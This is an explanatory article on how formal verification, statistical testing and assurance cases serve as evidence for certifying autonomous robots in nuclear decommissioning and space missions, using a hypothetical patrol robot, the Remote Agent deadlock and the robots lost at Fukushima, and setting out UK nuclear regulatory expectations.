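# Certifying autonomous robots for nuclear sites and space missions: formal verification as evidence in assurance cases

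## What does it mean to certify an autonomous robot?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses among possible actions and carries them out without a person directing each step. Nuclear operators, space agencies and manufacturers want such robots for work that is dangerous for people or too far away. Before a robot starts, someone has to accept the risk that it will do harm, and they will ask for evidence. Certification, in the loose sense, means gathering that evidence and having a responsible body accept it. Some of the evidence can come from formal verification, a family of mathematical methods for showing that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated property.

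British nuclear clean-up is a typical setting. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for the country's old nuclear sites, has 17 to decommission, and Sellafield alone accounts for about 85% of UK nuclear waste (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, *Safe-ROS*, 2025). A hypothetical example is a small four-wheeled robot that patrols one waste store. It carries a camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby surfaces. It drives between inspection points, photographs the drums and returns to a charger outside the room, and it must not hit anything. The example is a simpler version of the robot that Benjumea and colleagues programmed, and of a case from a workshop with six UK regulatory and assurance bodies, described in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025).

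### Remote operation, automation and autonomy

The patrol robot could work under several arrangements, which differ in who makes the decisions. In remote operation, a person outside the store steers the robot using its camera picture. The robot only has to supply a good picture and carry out commands accurately. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) reports that five operators controlled a two-armed manipulator called MASCOT this way at the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in England.

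An automated patrol robot would operate without a human at the controls, but its designers would have decided all its responses in advance. It would follow a fixed list of waypoints and halt whenever a lidar reading fell below a set threshold.

A robot becomes autonomous when its designers leave some decisions to it. Abeywickrama and colleagues use a definition in which a system is autonomous if it pursues a goal by making decisions and acting on them without full, direct human control. Fisher and colleagues describe a robot, similar to the patrol robot, that detects liquid creeping towards it while inspecting barrels of nuclear waste. It may not have the sensors to tell a harmful spill from water. It could analyse the liquid, or move out of the way and continue inspecting, and it must choose whom to inform. A competent human inspector would normally make these decisions on the spot, and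 no programmer can list all the answers in advance.

An operator and a robot can also share control. For example, the operator might mark a row of drums and leave the robot to find its own way there. Engineers have several scales for levels of autonomy, including a ten-level one by Sheridan and Verplank that ends with operation without human supervision. Fisher and colleagues advise anyone who quotes a level to say which scale it comes from. A single level can also mislead, because one robot may plan its route autonomously, stop by a fixed rule and wait for a person's approval before it enters a new room. The stopping rule, which matters most for preventing collisions, may well be the least autonomous part and the easiest to verify.

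Fisher and colleagues sketch a curve of how safety and effectiveness change as control passes from person to machine. Safety rises as soon as the person leaves the hazardous area, but effectiveness falls because remote control is slow and the operator sees poorly. Delegating decisions to the robot can restore effectiveness, but it also removes the human who would otherwise step in at a difficult moment, so the verification has to be stronger. The curve illustrates views that they describe as often anecdotal, and they offer no measurements to support it.

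### Checking the robot and accepting the risk

Engineers divide the checking into verification and validation. *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), a set of workshop slides from Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses "verification" for checks on each phase of production and "validation" for comparing the finished, integrated system with its specification. Many engineers use "validation" more widely, to include checking whether the system meets the real need. Suppose the specification requires the patrol robot to halt 20 centimetres from any obstacle at lidar height, and verification shows that it does. If the robot then drives into a pipe that juts out below the lidar's scanning plane, the specification was wrong, and only validation in the wider sense could have revealed that.

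Someone then has to accept the result, and "certified" can refer to three different acts. First, a certification body may compare a product with a published standard, such as IEC 61508 on the functional safety of electronic systems, and issue a certificate of conformity. The certificate applies to the product wherever it is used. This route is not well developed for autonomous robots. In the workshop reported by Abeywickrama and colleagues, participants named the lack of established standards and benchmarks as an obstacle to approval.

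A nuclear regulator gives permission for an activity on a site. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* states that the licensee, the company that holds the site's nuclear licence, keeps the primary responsibility for safety. Under Licence Condition 23, the licensee must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, according to ONR guidance to its inspectors. ONR can also set a hold point, which its *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) defines as a point beyond which the licensee may not proceed until ONR releases it. Because the permission is for an activity, permission to use a robot in one store does not automatically cover using it in another.

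A space agency that sends its own rover to another planet owns both the machine and the mission, and its own officials can weigh the evidence and accept the remaining risk on its behalf. There may be no outside body that licenses the rover's driving decisions.

### The assurance case

Evidence often reaches these bodies in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Without the argument, a reader would have to work out which claim each test log or proof supports and whether together they are enough.

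Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents such an argument as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers, maintains the definition of GSN, and its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the third version. Outside the nuclear industry, Witulski (2016) used GSN in *GSN Radiation Assurance COTS Spacecraft* to argue that spacecraft made with commercial parts can withstand radiation. A small part of the patrol robot's diagram might contain six elements.

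| Element | Shape | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The patrol robot does not collide with anything in Store A. |
| Context C1 | Box with rounded ends | Store A has a level floor and fixed drums, and nobody enters during a patrol. |
| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argument over the steps from detecting an obstacle to standing still. |
| Assumption A1 | Oval marked "A" | The lidar detects every obstacle in the robot's path. |
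| Sub-goal G2 | Rectangle | The stop program orders a halt whenever the lidar reports an obstacle too close. |
| Solution Sn1 | Circle | Model-checking results for the stop program. |

A goal is a claim, and a solution is a reference to an item of evidence. Lines with solid arrowheads, which mean "supported by", run from G1 down to S1, from S1 to G2 and from G2 to Sn1. Lines with hollow arrowheads, which mean "in context of", connect G1 to C1 and S1 to A1. The context C1 limits G1 to Store A as described. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Because A1 is attached to the strategy S1, it applies to everything beneath S1.

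Setting out the fragment in GSN makes it easier for a reviewer to see where to object, though SCSC warns that it does not establish the argument's truth. Even if G2 is true, G1 does not follow, because ordering the robot to halt does not guarantee that it stops in time. The argument needs another sub-goal, that the brakes stop the robot within the distance left, and the evidence for it would probably come from trials on the store's floor. Until someone develops that branch, the author can mark the sub-goal as unfinished with a hollow diamond beneath it. A1 is weaker still, because the argument fails if the lidar misses a single drum.

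### Models, properties and a first formula

The evidence in Sn1 begins with a model, a simplified mathematical description of the system. A small model of the patrol robot could record three yes-or-no facts: whether an obstacle is too close, whether the robot has stopped, and whether a new waypoint message is waiting. These facts give eight possible states, and the model also lists which states may follow each one. It omits other details, such as the robot's weight and the dust on its lidar.

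A property is a precise statement that is either true or false of the model. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe two common kinds: a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property that something good will eventually happen. Engineers often write both in temporal logic, a logic for statements about order in time. "Whenever the robot is too close, it is eventually stopped" becomes:

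□ (too_close → ◇ stopped)

The box, □, means "always", so everything in the brackets after it holds now and at every later moment. The statement too_close is true whenever an obstacle is nearer than the threshold, and stopped is true whenever the robot is standing still. The arrow, →, means "if … then", and the diamond, ◇, means "eventually", which is now or at some later moment. The whole line reads "Always, if too close, then eventually stopped."

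The formula is weaker than it sounds. A robot satisfies it even if it knocks over a drum and halts a minute later, or halts for an instant and then drives into the drum. A robot that never comes too close to anything also satisfies it, because the "if" part is never true. The formula is technically a liveness property, although its purpose is safety. Replacing "eventually" with "within half a second" makes it a safety property and brings it closer to what the store's operator wants.

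### Three ways to check a property

Model checking automatically searches every state that a model can reach to see whether a property holds. If it does, we write M ⊨ φ, "the model M satisfies the property φ". Suppose the programmer has made the robot handle any waiting waypoint before it checks the lidar warning. The checker will return a counterexample, a path in which an obstacle comes close but new waypoints keep arriving, so the robot never gets to the warning. A tester who sent waypoints one at a time could easily miss this. The search can become very large, because each yes-or-no fact added to the model doubles the number of combinations, and twenty such facts already give more than a million. Some tools search the executions of the actual program instead of a separate model, which Benjumea and colleagues call model checking of programs.

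Deductive verification replaces the search with logical inference. It aims to prove that a description of the system, ψ, implies the property, φ, written ⊢ ψ ⇒ φ. For example, the contract for a routine that finds the smallest lidar reading in a scan might require it to return the smallest number in any non-empty list. The proof shows that after the routine's loop has processed k readings, the stored value is the smallest of those k. This is true after one reading. If it is true after k readings, it is still true after the next, because the routine keeps the smaller of the stored value and the new one. The result therefore holds for a list of any length, which checking cases one by one could not establish. However, someone has to write the contract, and if it is badly chosen, the proof provides little assurance.

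Runtime monitoring checks the robot while it works. A monitor is a program that compares the robot's messages with a formal property and reports or reacts to any violation. It covers only the current run, but it checks the real machine in the real store. The formula as first written had no deadline, so a monitor for it could never report a violation, however long the robot kept moving, because the stop might still come in the next second. With the half-second limit, the monitor can raise the alarm as soon as that time passes without a stop.

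### The gap between model and robot

Model checking and deductive verification yield results about a model or a program, while a certificate or permission applies to a physical machine in a particular place. For the patrol robot to stop for a drum, light from its lidar must hit the drum and return. The reading must then pass as a message through the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used middleware that connects a robot's programs, before the stop program can set too_close to true. The halt order must then reach the motors, and the tyres must grip. A proof about the stop program covers only one of these steps. Fisher and colleagues hold that engineers can formally verify that a system always tries to make the right decision, but "can never guarantee what the external effects of any decision will be".

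Other assumptions concern the site. For the nuclear inspection mission that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe, two of them are that the robot has a detailed map of the inspection points and that radiation levels stay stable once it is in the room. If the radiation rose and damaged the lidar, every theorem about the stop program would still be true, but the robot would be driving without a working lidar.

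## Why is testing not enough?

Trials are necessary because a proof covers only part of a robot, while a trial in the store exercises the lidar, messages, motors and tyres together on the real floor. But trials seldom reveal rare failures, which can be very serious where nobody can reach the robot.

### Failures out of reach

A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, depending on the planets' positions. If a rover starts to slide down a slope, its controllers may not see the first picture until 22 minutes later, and their command to stop would take another 22 minutes to arrive. The rover therefore has to respond to the slide on its own. If it fails, nobody can go and repair it, and engineers can send new software only while its radio and computer still work. In *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, Lowry links Mars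 mission failures to software faults and expects rovers that navigate long distances on their own to need highly reliable software.

In a nuclear building, signals reach the robot without delay, but radiation may keep people from following it. Fisher and colleagues warn that a remote operator's mistake may shut the system down if nobody can correct it on the spot. A stranded robot can also block later work. World Nuclear News' *Robot enters Fukushima Daiichi unit 1 containment vessel* describes a robot that travelled through a pipe 10 centimetres wide to enter the vessel around a damaged reactor in Japan. If it had jammed, no other robot could have used the pipe until someone cleared it. Arai (2019), in *Robots Technology for Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Stations*, advises designers to keep robots for these vessels small enough to rescue. A contaminated robot also irradiates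 the people who handle it during recovery, a problem that Kawatsuma, in *Nuclearized Robotics*, lists among the lessons of the Fukushima accident.

### How many hours a claim needs

The operator of such a robot wants a low failure rate and evidence for it. Let λ be the number of dangerous failures per hour, and assume that it stays constant. If the program handles K sensor readings an hour and mishandles each with a small probability p, then λ = Kp. In t hours it handles Kt readings, and the probability that it gets them all right is:

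(1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ e^(−λt)

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use this model of failure. Now suppose the operator wants to claim that λ is below a limit r. If the claim is false, the robot might still get through the test by luck, with a probability of at most e^(−rt). For 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough to keep that probability down to 5%:

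e^(−rt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same rule, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99% confidence.

| Claimed failure rate, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | One robot running day and night, for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years |
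| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 years |
| Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |

Ten identical robots could complete the first test in about four months, which a determined operator could manage, but they would need more than three centuries to complete the last one.

For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency stop, the same arithmetic applies to demands instead of hours. To show that the patrol robot fails to stop in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with obstacles, testers need about 3,000 encounters without a collision. Some nuclear requirements are far stricter. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands.

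These figures assume that no failures occur during testing. If one failure occurs and the engineers leave the program unchanged, the amount of testing required rises from 3/r to about 4.7/r. If they repair the fault, they have a new program and the repair may have introduced another fault, so strictly the count starts again from zero.

A second derivation uses Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with an opinion and revises it as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and of another 9,000, one in ten. An observer who wants more confidence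 must get it from a source other than the test.

For the test hours to count, Ladkin and Littlewood also require that the testers detect every failure and that the test inputs follow exactly the same distribution as those in later use. For the patrol robot, 30,000 hours in an empty corridor would be poor evidence of its reliability in a store full of drums. Engineers also don't always know which inputs matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on GPS, the satellite positioning system, and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

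### Attempts to get round the limit

Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does little to shorten testing, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first and later repairs improve reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted an improvement curve to six experimental programs to estimate when each would reach a standard typical of aircraft control, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

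Separate teams can also write the same program independently, with a vote among the versions deciding the output. If two versions each failed independently once in 1,000 demands, they would fail together only once in a million. But some inputs are hard for every team, and different teams make similar mistakes on them. The experiments that Littlewood and Strigini review found that voting improved reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently.

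Simulation is the most useful of these approaches. A thousand computers that each run a virtual patrol robot at 100 times normal speed would complete 30 million hours in under two weeks. Butler and Finelli doubted that accelerated testing would help with real-time software, partly because checking each answer also takes time. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they said doubts then arise about the simulator and the program that judges whether each run was correct. If the simulated floor is always dry, the tests will never show that the tyres slip on a wet one.

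Some evidence suggests that even a crude simulator can be useful. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who could reproduce in a simple simulation all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field tests. However, they knew what to look for, and finding unknown bugs is harder.

How much reliability testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Littlewood and Strigini had meant this, but complained in 2011 that other writers credited them with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. An operator who needs only modest reliability from a slow patrol robot may well be able to demonstrate it by testing.

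### The case for checking every possibility

Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli point out that its faults are there from the start, and that whether they cause a failure depends on which inputs happen to arrive. Testing covers only a sample of those inputs. A small sample is informative for a steel beam, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs lack this continuity. A program that stops a robot before it hits an obstacle might work at distances of 19 and 21 centimetres but fail at exactly 20.

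The main argument for formal verification is that a model checker searches rare orders of events as well as common ones, even an order that arises once in 10 million hours of operation. This argument is strongest for programs that run several activities at once, because the number of possible orders grows very quickly and testers control few of them.

Luckcuck adds that physical tests of an unfinished robot can be dangerous for the testers and slow to set up, whereas engineers can check a design before anyone builds it. Writing requirements in a formal language also removes ambiguities that a test team might interpret differently. He recommends using formal methods alongside testing and other good engineering practice.

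Littlewood and Strigini were more reserved in 1993. They expected better techniques to reduce the mistakes that people and tools make in proofs, but saw no such remedy for the gap between the model and the real product. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no problem at the time for which they did. In 2011 they found that the tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such figures, turning a proof into a failure rate takes further argument, and much of the case for formal verification rests on individual examples.

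### The Remote Agent

The best-known example in space robotics is the Remote Agent, a program that NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed to control a spacecraft without step-by-step commands from Earth. It flew on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to try out new technology. One component planned the activities, a second diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plan by running many tasks at once. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked parts of the Executive in 1997 and again in 1999.

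In the first check they used SPIN, a model checker for programs whose parts run concurrently. They reduced about 3,000 lines of the Executive's LISP code to a 500-line model. The modeling took about 12 person-weeks, and the verification took roughly another week. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and finished within 20 seconds.

The model concerned the way tasks reserve the conditions they need. A task that takes photographs, for instance, needs the camera to stay on, and it records this in a table of locks. A background program called the daemon compares the table with the actual state of the spacecraft. If the camera goes off unexpectedly, the daemon has to interrupt the task. The team wrote this requirement in the same form as the patrol robot's stopping rule:

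□ (property_broken → ◇ tasks_informed)

SPIN found that the requirement could fail. The exercise uncovered five errors in all. Four were caused by tasks interleaving in unexpected ways, and the other was a harmless inefficiency. In one of the four, the daemon checked for changes, found none and prepared to sleep. If the camera turned off after that check but before the daemon was asleep, the daemon missed the signal.

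The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, with 70% of the experiment's objectives complete, controllers noticed that it had not carried out a command as expected. The spacecraft was healthy, but the Remote Agent's Executive had blocked because two tasks were in deadlock, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

One task, A, repeats a short loop in which it compares a counter of type-1 signals with the value it last stored. If the two are equal, no new signal has arrived, and A sleeps until one does. It then updates the stored value and sends a type-2 signal to the other task, B. Task B sends the type-1 signals and needs type-2 signals from A to keep going. The deadlock arises in four steps, shown here with invented counter values.

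| Step | Task A | Task B | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remembers 5, reads 5, and is about to sleep | Running | 5 |
| 2 | Paused, still awake | Sends a type-1 signal, which wakes nobody | 6 |
| 3 | Paused, still awake | Goes to sleep until a type-2 signal comes | 6 |
| 4 | Resumes and goes to sleep until a type-1 signal comes | Asleep | 6 |

Task A has already done its comparison, so it misses the counter's change to 6. The error occurs only if B's signal arrives in the short gap between A's comparison and its sleep. A slightly earlier signal would have let A read 6 and carry on, and a slightly later one would have woken it. The fix is to put the comparison and the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler may not interrupt. Havelund and colleagues had suggested this for the daemon two years earlier.

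The error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing at JPL. By the 3/r rule, 300 hours without a failure supports only a claim of fewer than one failure per 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a failure within 20 hours is about 18%. The failure in flight would therefore have been consistent with the test results even if the tests had matched flight conditions perfectly. They did not, because the timing of concurrent tasks depends on what else the computer is doing, and the testers had not anticipated the conditions that arose in flight.

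A group at Ames then tried to find the error without help from the flight team. They knew only that it involved communication between the planner and the Executive. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and the others modeled those lines in Java. A translator called Java PathFinder converted the Java model into one that SPIN could check, and SPIN reported the deadlock. The work lasted from a Friday afternoon to Sunday morning.

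The episode is good evidence that model checking can find errors that long testing misses and that occur in operation, but weaker evidence that it would have prevented the failure in flight. The first check had covered another part of the Executive, and programmers wrote the faulty code after that check had ended. The group was evaluating the method and had not been asked to verify the whole program. They had also simplified the code by hand, without proving that the simplified version kept every error of the original. In the second check, people spotted the suspicious pattern before any tool did, partly because they remembered the daemon, and then used the tool to demonstrate the error.

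Ordinary debugging also worked. The flight team found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon, the same day the fault appeared, and on Friday it ran a six-hour scenario that completed the remaining objectives. The designers had included a single command that would disable the Remote Agent, so the deadlock never threatened the main mission. Engineers wrote a patch, but mission managers decided not to send it because they thought it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

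### The robots lost at Fukushima Daiichi

The Remote Agent failed because of its software, but most of the robots lost at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant seem to have failed for other reasons. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has sent in dozens of remotely controlled machines since an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the plant in March 2011. Kawatsuma counts more than 20 robots in the emergency response up to December 2011, two of which did not return.

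One of the two was Quince, a tracked robot whose last listed mission was a survey of five floors of Unit 2 on 20 October 2011. Its communication cable was the likely cause. According to Nuclear Engineering International, later versions had a fully automatic cable winder and a radio link as well as a wired one.

In April 2015 TEPCO sent two shape-changing robots into the containment vessel of Unit 1. The first got stuck after about 10 metres, according to Defense One's *These Robots Are Stranded Inside a Nuclear Disaster* (2015). The second completed its mission, but TEPCO abandoned it after radiation damaged its camera. BloombergNEF also reports that one of the robots got stuck in a gap. Asia Times attributes the loss of a snake-like robot that month to radiation, but it may have confused the two robots.

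In February 2017 the Scorpion robot stopped 3 metres short of the point where it was meant to look for melted fuel in Unit 2. Asia Times reports that it became entangled in debris and that its operators cut the cable. Fortune (2016) counted five robots that had failed to return from the reactors by March 2016. It is unclear what caused the loss of the second robot lost in 2011 or the fifth in that count.

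Two engineers close to the work have listed the causes in general terms. Asama (2024), in *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi*, names communication failures, operator error and radiation as direct factors, and the use of prototypes and the unknown environment as background factors. Arai's list adds cable handling, lighting and vision. Neither list includes faulty software, but neither has numbers, and "communication failure" could include some software faults.

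Surveys of the site, full-scale mock-ups and physical tests give better evidence about hazards such as the debris in the Scorpion's path than a proof about its software would. In one test that Asama presents, engineers exposed four cameras of the same model to gamma radiation. The cameras failed after 23, 54, 82 and 94 minutes, at doses between 141 and 224 grays. Software combined their pictures into a view from above the robot and kept producing a view from the remaining cameras as the others failed. Formal verification could help show that such software copes with any combination of lost cameras, but engineers had to irradiate the cameras to learn how long they last.

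The Fukushima losses are only a partial guide to autonomous robots, because people were driving these machines. The first robot in Unit 1's containment vessel, for example, worked at the end of a 40-metre control cable. The software made few decisions, so it had little opportunity to make bad ones. In an autonomous robot, the program would make some of the choices behind Asama's "misoperation", such as whether to drive on over an uneven grating, and a model checker could then examine those choices.

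## What does a nuclear regulator ask for?

In Great Britain, ONR assesses a robot's software only as part of the licensee's safety case. How much it expects of the software depends on what would happen if the software failed and on what else would prevent harm.

### The duty to reduce risk

British nuclear safety law mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the operator. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety engineers usually speak of reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which amounts to the same test. Courts have traditionally taken this test to mean that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

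For the patrol robot, the test means comparing alternatives. A rubber bumper that cuts power to the motors costs little, so an operator would struggle to justify leaving it out. A formal proof of the stop program costs more and may be disproportionate if the robot is too slow and light to damage a drum. The comparison also has to include the dose a person would receive doing the patrol instead. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on discussions with the industry about artificial intelligence (AI), recommends weighing the benefits and risks of a new system against other options over its whole life.

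Inspectors often judge whether an operator has done enough against relevant good practice, meaning the standards and controls the industry already uses for similar risks. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports a new ONR policy emphasising that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. An operator may therefore choose another method and argue that it is just as safe. Pumps and cranes have plenty of established practice to follow, but ONR describes good practice for AI in nuclear plants as still emerging and not yet validated by extensive use. The law thus permits an autonomous robot, but its operator has to work out largely alone what evidence would be convincing.

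### The principles and their revision

ONR's inspectors assess safety cases using its Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs). Most of these are guidance, not legal requirements, and inspectors choose the ones that suit the case. The current edition, *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (ONR, 2014), was last revised in January 2020. When ONR (2025) announced a review, it planned to publish a new edition in summer 2026. Instead it put a draft out for consultation from 27 July to 18 September 2026, and ONR (2026) now aims to publish the final version in December.

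According to ONR's consultation document (2026), the draft is much shorter and puts more weight on a graded approach, in which the depth of the safety demonstration grows with the risk. The draft replaces the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems", because safety can also depend on programmable chips that run no ordinary software. ONR also stresses that safety cases are primarily for the people who run a plant and only secondarily for the regulator. The numbers may change again, since ONR intends to update its risk framework after a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

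ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) has no chapter on robots or autonomy among its 18, so general principles would have to cover them. Several would affect the patrol robot's design. Safety systems should avoid complexity and reveal their own faults as they occur, which favours a small stop program separate from the software that plans routes. Nobody should be able to alter a safety system's logic or data except through secured maintenance arrangements, a requirement that would be hard to reconcile with a stop program that kept learning while it worked. If a person has to watch an automatic function and take over when it fails, designers should allow for the time and information the person needs to understand the situation.

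### Who owns the safety case

The licensee cannot delegate its responsibility for safety to the company that built the robot. ONR expects the safety case to be owned by people in the licensee's organisation who are directly responsible for safety. They have to understand it well enough to run the plant by it, even if a contractor wrote most of it. The draft also says the owner should check that any text written by AI is fit for purpose, and tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis.

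Ownership is difficult when the robot is a commercial product. A licensee has to be what ONR calls an intelligent customer, knowing enough to judge what it is buying, but ONR finds that the nuclear sector is short of the skills to do this for AI. Suppliers may also withhold evidence that they regard as their intellectual property. This can rule out some kinds of formal verification. For example, without the source code of a stop program, a licensee cannot have anyone prove properties of that code.

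Licence Condition 23 requires the safety case to identify the conditions and limits that safety depends on, and these become operating rules. They include the assumptions behind a proof. The patrol robot's argument assumed that nobody enters Store A during a patrol. Someone has to make that true, for example with a door that stays locked while the robot is away from its charger, and someone has to inspect the lock. If the operator later rearranges the drums or installs a new version of the software, the safety case has to change too, and the proof may need repeating.

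### From a radiation dose to a failure rate

Inspectors judge how serious a risk is by comparing the operator's estimate with two levels. ONR regards a risk above the *basic safety level* as unacceptable. If the risk is below the *regulatory focus level* and the estimate is credible, inspectors should not ask for further improvements. If the risk is between the two levels, inspectors and the operator discuss whether the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

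The levels for accidents on a site depend on the dose, measured in millisieverts (mSv). For any single accident that gives someone on the site between 2 and 20 mSv, the draft sets the basic safety level at one accident in ten years and the focus level at one in 1,000 years. The levels have no legal force, and ONR does not want operators to treat the focus level as a target. Engineers can still use both levels to estimate how reliable a robot has to be.

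Suppose the patrol robot drives for 1,000 hours a year and a burst drum would give a nearby worker a dose of 10 mSv. If every collision burst a drum, the robot could collide no more than once in a million hours of driving to stay within the focus level. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take 3 million collision-free hours by the 3/r rule. If only one collision in 100 burst a drum, the limit would be one collision in 10,000 hours, and 30,000 collision-free hours would be enough. Engineers could support the one-in-100 figure, and so avoid another 2.97 million hours of testing, by driving the robot into about 300 drums without breaking one, provided the drums were as corroded as those in the store.

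The route-planning software also affects the risk, even with a separate stop program to correct its mistakes. Suppose the stop program fails once in 1,000 demands. A planner that brings the robot too close to a drum once in ten hours makes 100 demands a year, which leads to one collision in ten years and keeps the risk at the focus level. A planner that does so ten times an hour makes 10,000 demands a year, which leads to ten collisions a year and a burst drum about once in ten years, the basic safety level. ONR therefore asks operators to ensure that ordinary control systems do not make excessive demands on safety systems.

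The accident levels exclude the risk to people who go in afterwards for recovery work, such as retrieving a stranded robot. Their dose falls under the general duty to restrict exposure to radiation.

### Categories and classes

Engineers also rank what has to happen and the equipment that makes it happen. A safety function, such as keeping radioactive material inside its containers, belongs to Category A, B or C, with A the most important. The equipment then receives a class according to how much the function depends on it. Britain prescribes no single scheme, but the draft uses this one:

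| Class | Safety measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | A principal means of fulfilling a Category A function |
| 2 | A significant contribution to a Category A function, or a principal means of fulfilling a Category B function |
| 3 | Any other contribution to a categorised function |

Suppose that keeping the drums intact is a Category B function. If the stop program is the principal means of preventing the robot from damaging them, it belongs to Class 2. If the operator bolts a steel rail to the floor in front of the drums, the rail becomes the principal means and the program moves down to Class 3. Designers of Class 1 and 2 equipment should follow nuclear standards or other established national or international ones, and justify any that are not specific to the nuclear industry. For Class 3, they may use an appropriate general standard where no nuclear one exists, so installing the rail may save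 more work than a formal proof of the program would.

ONR also expects designers to prevent a failure in lower-class equipment from spreading to higher-class equipment, and whatever prevents the spread is assigned the higher class. This applies to the error in which new waypoints kept arriving and the patrol robot never reached its lidar warning. If the planner is in Class 3 and the stop program is in Class 2, the code that prevents waypoints from delaying a stop has to meet the Class 2 standard. That code is small and has a precise requirement, so it is a good candidate for model checking.

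### Two kinds of evidence for software

ONR has long asked for two kinds of evidence about safety software. *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK* (Parkes, 2022) explains both for commercial off-the-shelf products. The first, *production excellence*, shows that the developers worked to a high standard at every stage, from the first specification to the commissioned system. For the second, *independent confidence-building measures*, other people assess the software with techniques that differ from those used to produce it.

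Good production and independent assessment are complementary, because a careful developer can still misunderstand a requirement, and an outside assessor who sees only the finished program can examine only part of its behaviour. In a safety report for a planned reactor, EDF Energy (2012) used both kinds of evidence, including statistical testing, to justify software-based systems. ONR's inspectors have a separate guide, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which is due for its next major review in December 2026. The draft principle on programmable safety systems calls for both without using their older names, and the amount of independent assessment depends on how much reliability the operator claims.

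The draft principle does not mention formal verification, so an operator may offer it as evidence but does not have to. However, ONR hosts a document on nuclear safety software that has separate chapters on formal methods and independent assessment.

Under Parkes's definitions, a proof could support either part of the justification, depending on who produced it and how. If the programmers model-check their design before they write the code, the result is evidence of good production. If a separate team later uses a different tool to prove properties of the finished code, that proof can count as a confidence-building measure. It would be hard to count one proof as both. A programmer who wrongly thinks the lidar reports distances in centimetres rather than millimetres will probably make the same mistake in the model and in the program, and the proof will still succeed.

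The draft principle sets no numerical limit on the reliability that an operator may claim for software. Instead, ONR expects a claim to reflect how new the equipment is, how much it has been used in similar surroundings, and what remains uncertain. An autonomous robot is at a disadvantage on all three. If an operator cannot demonstrate the reliability of one safety system, adding a second, different system can reduce what each has to achieve. As with separately written versions of a program, the gain shrinks if both can fail together. For instance, the patrol robot's bumper switch and stop program both depend on the same brakes. ONR therefore asks for evidence that the systems do not share faults, and mentions using different technologies as one way to achieve this.

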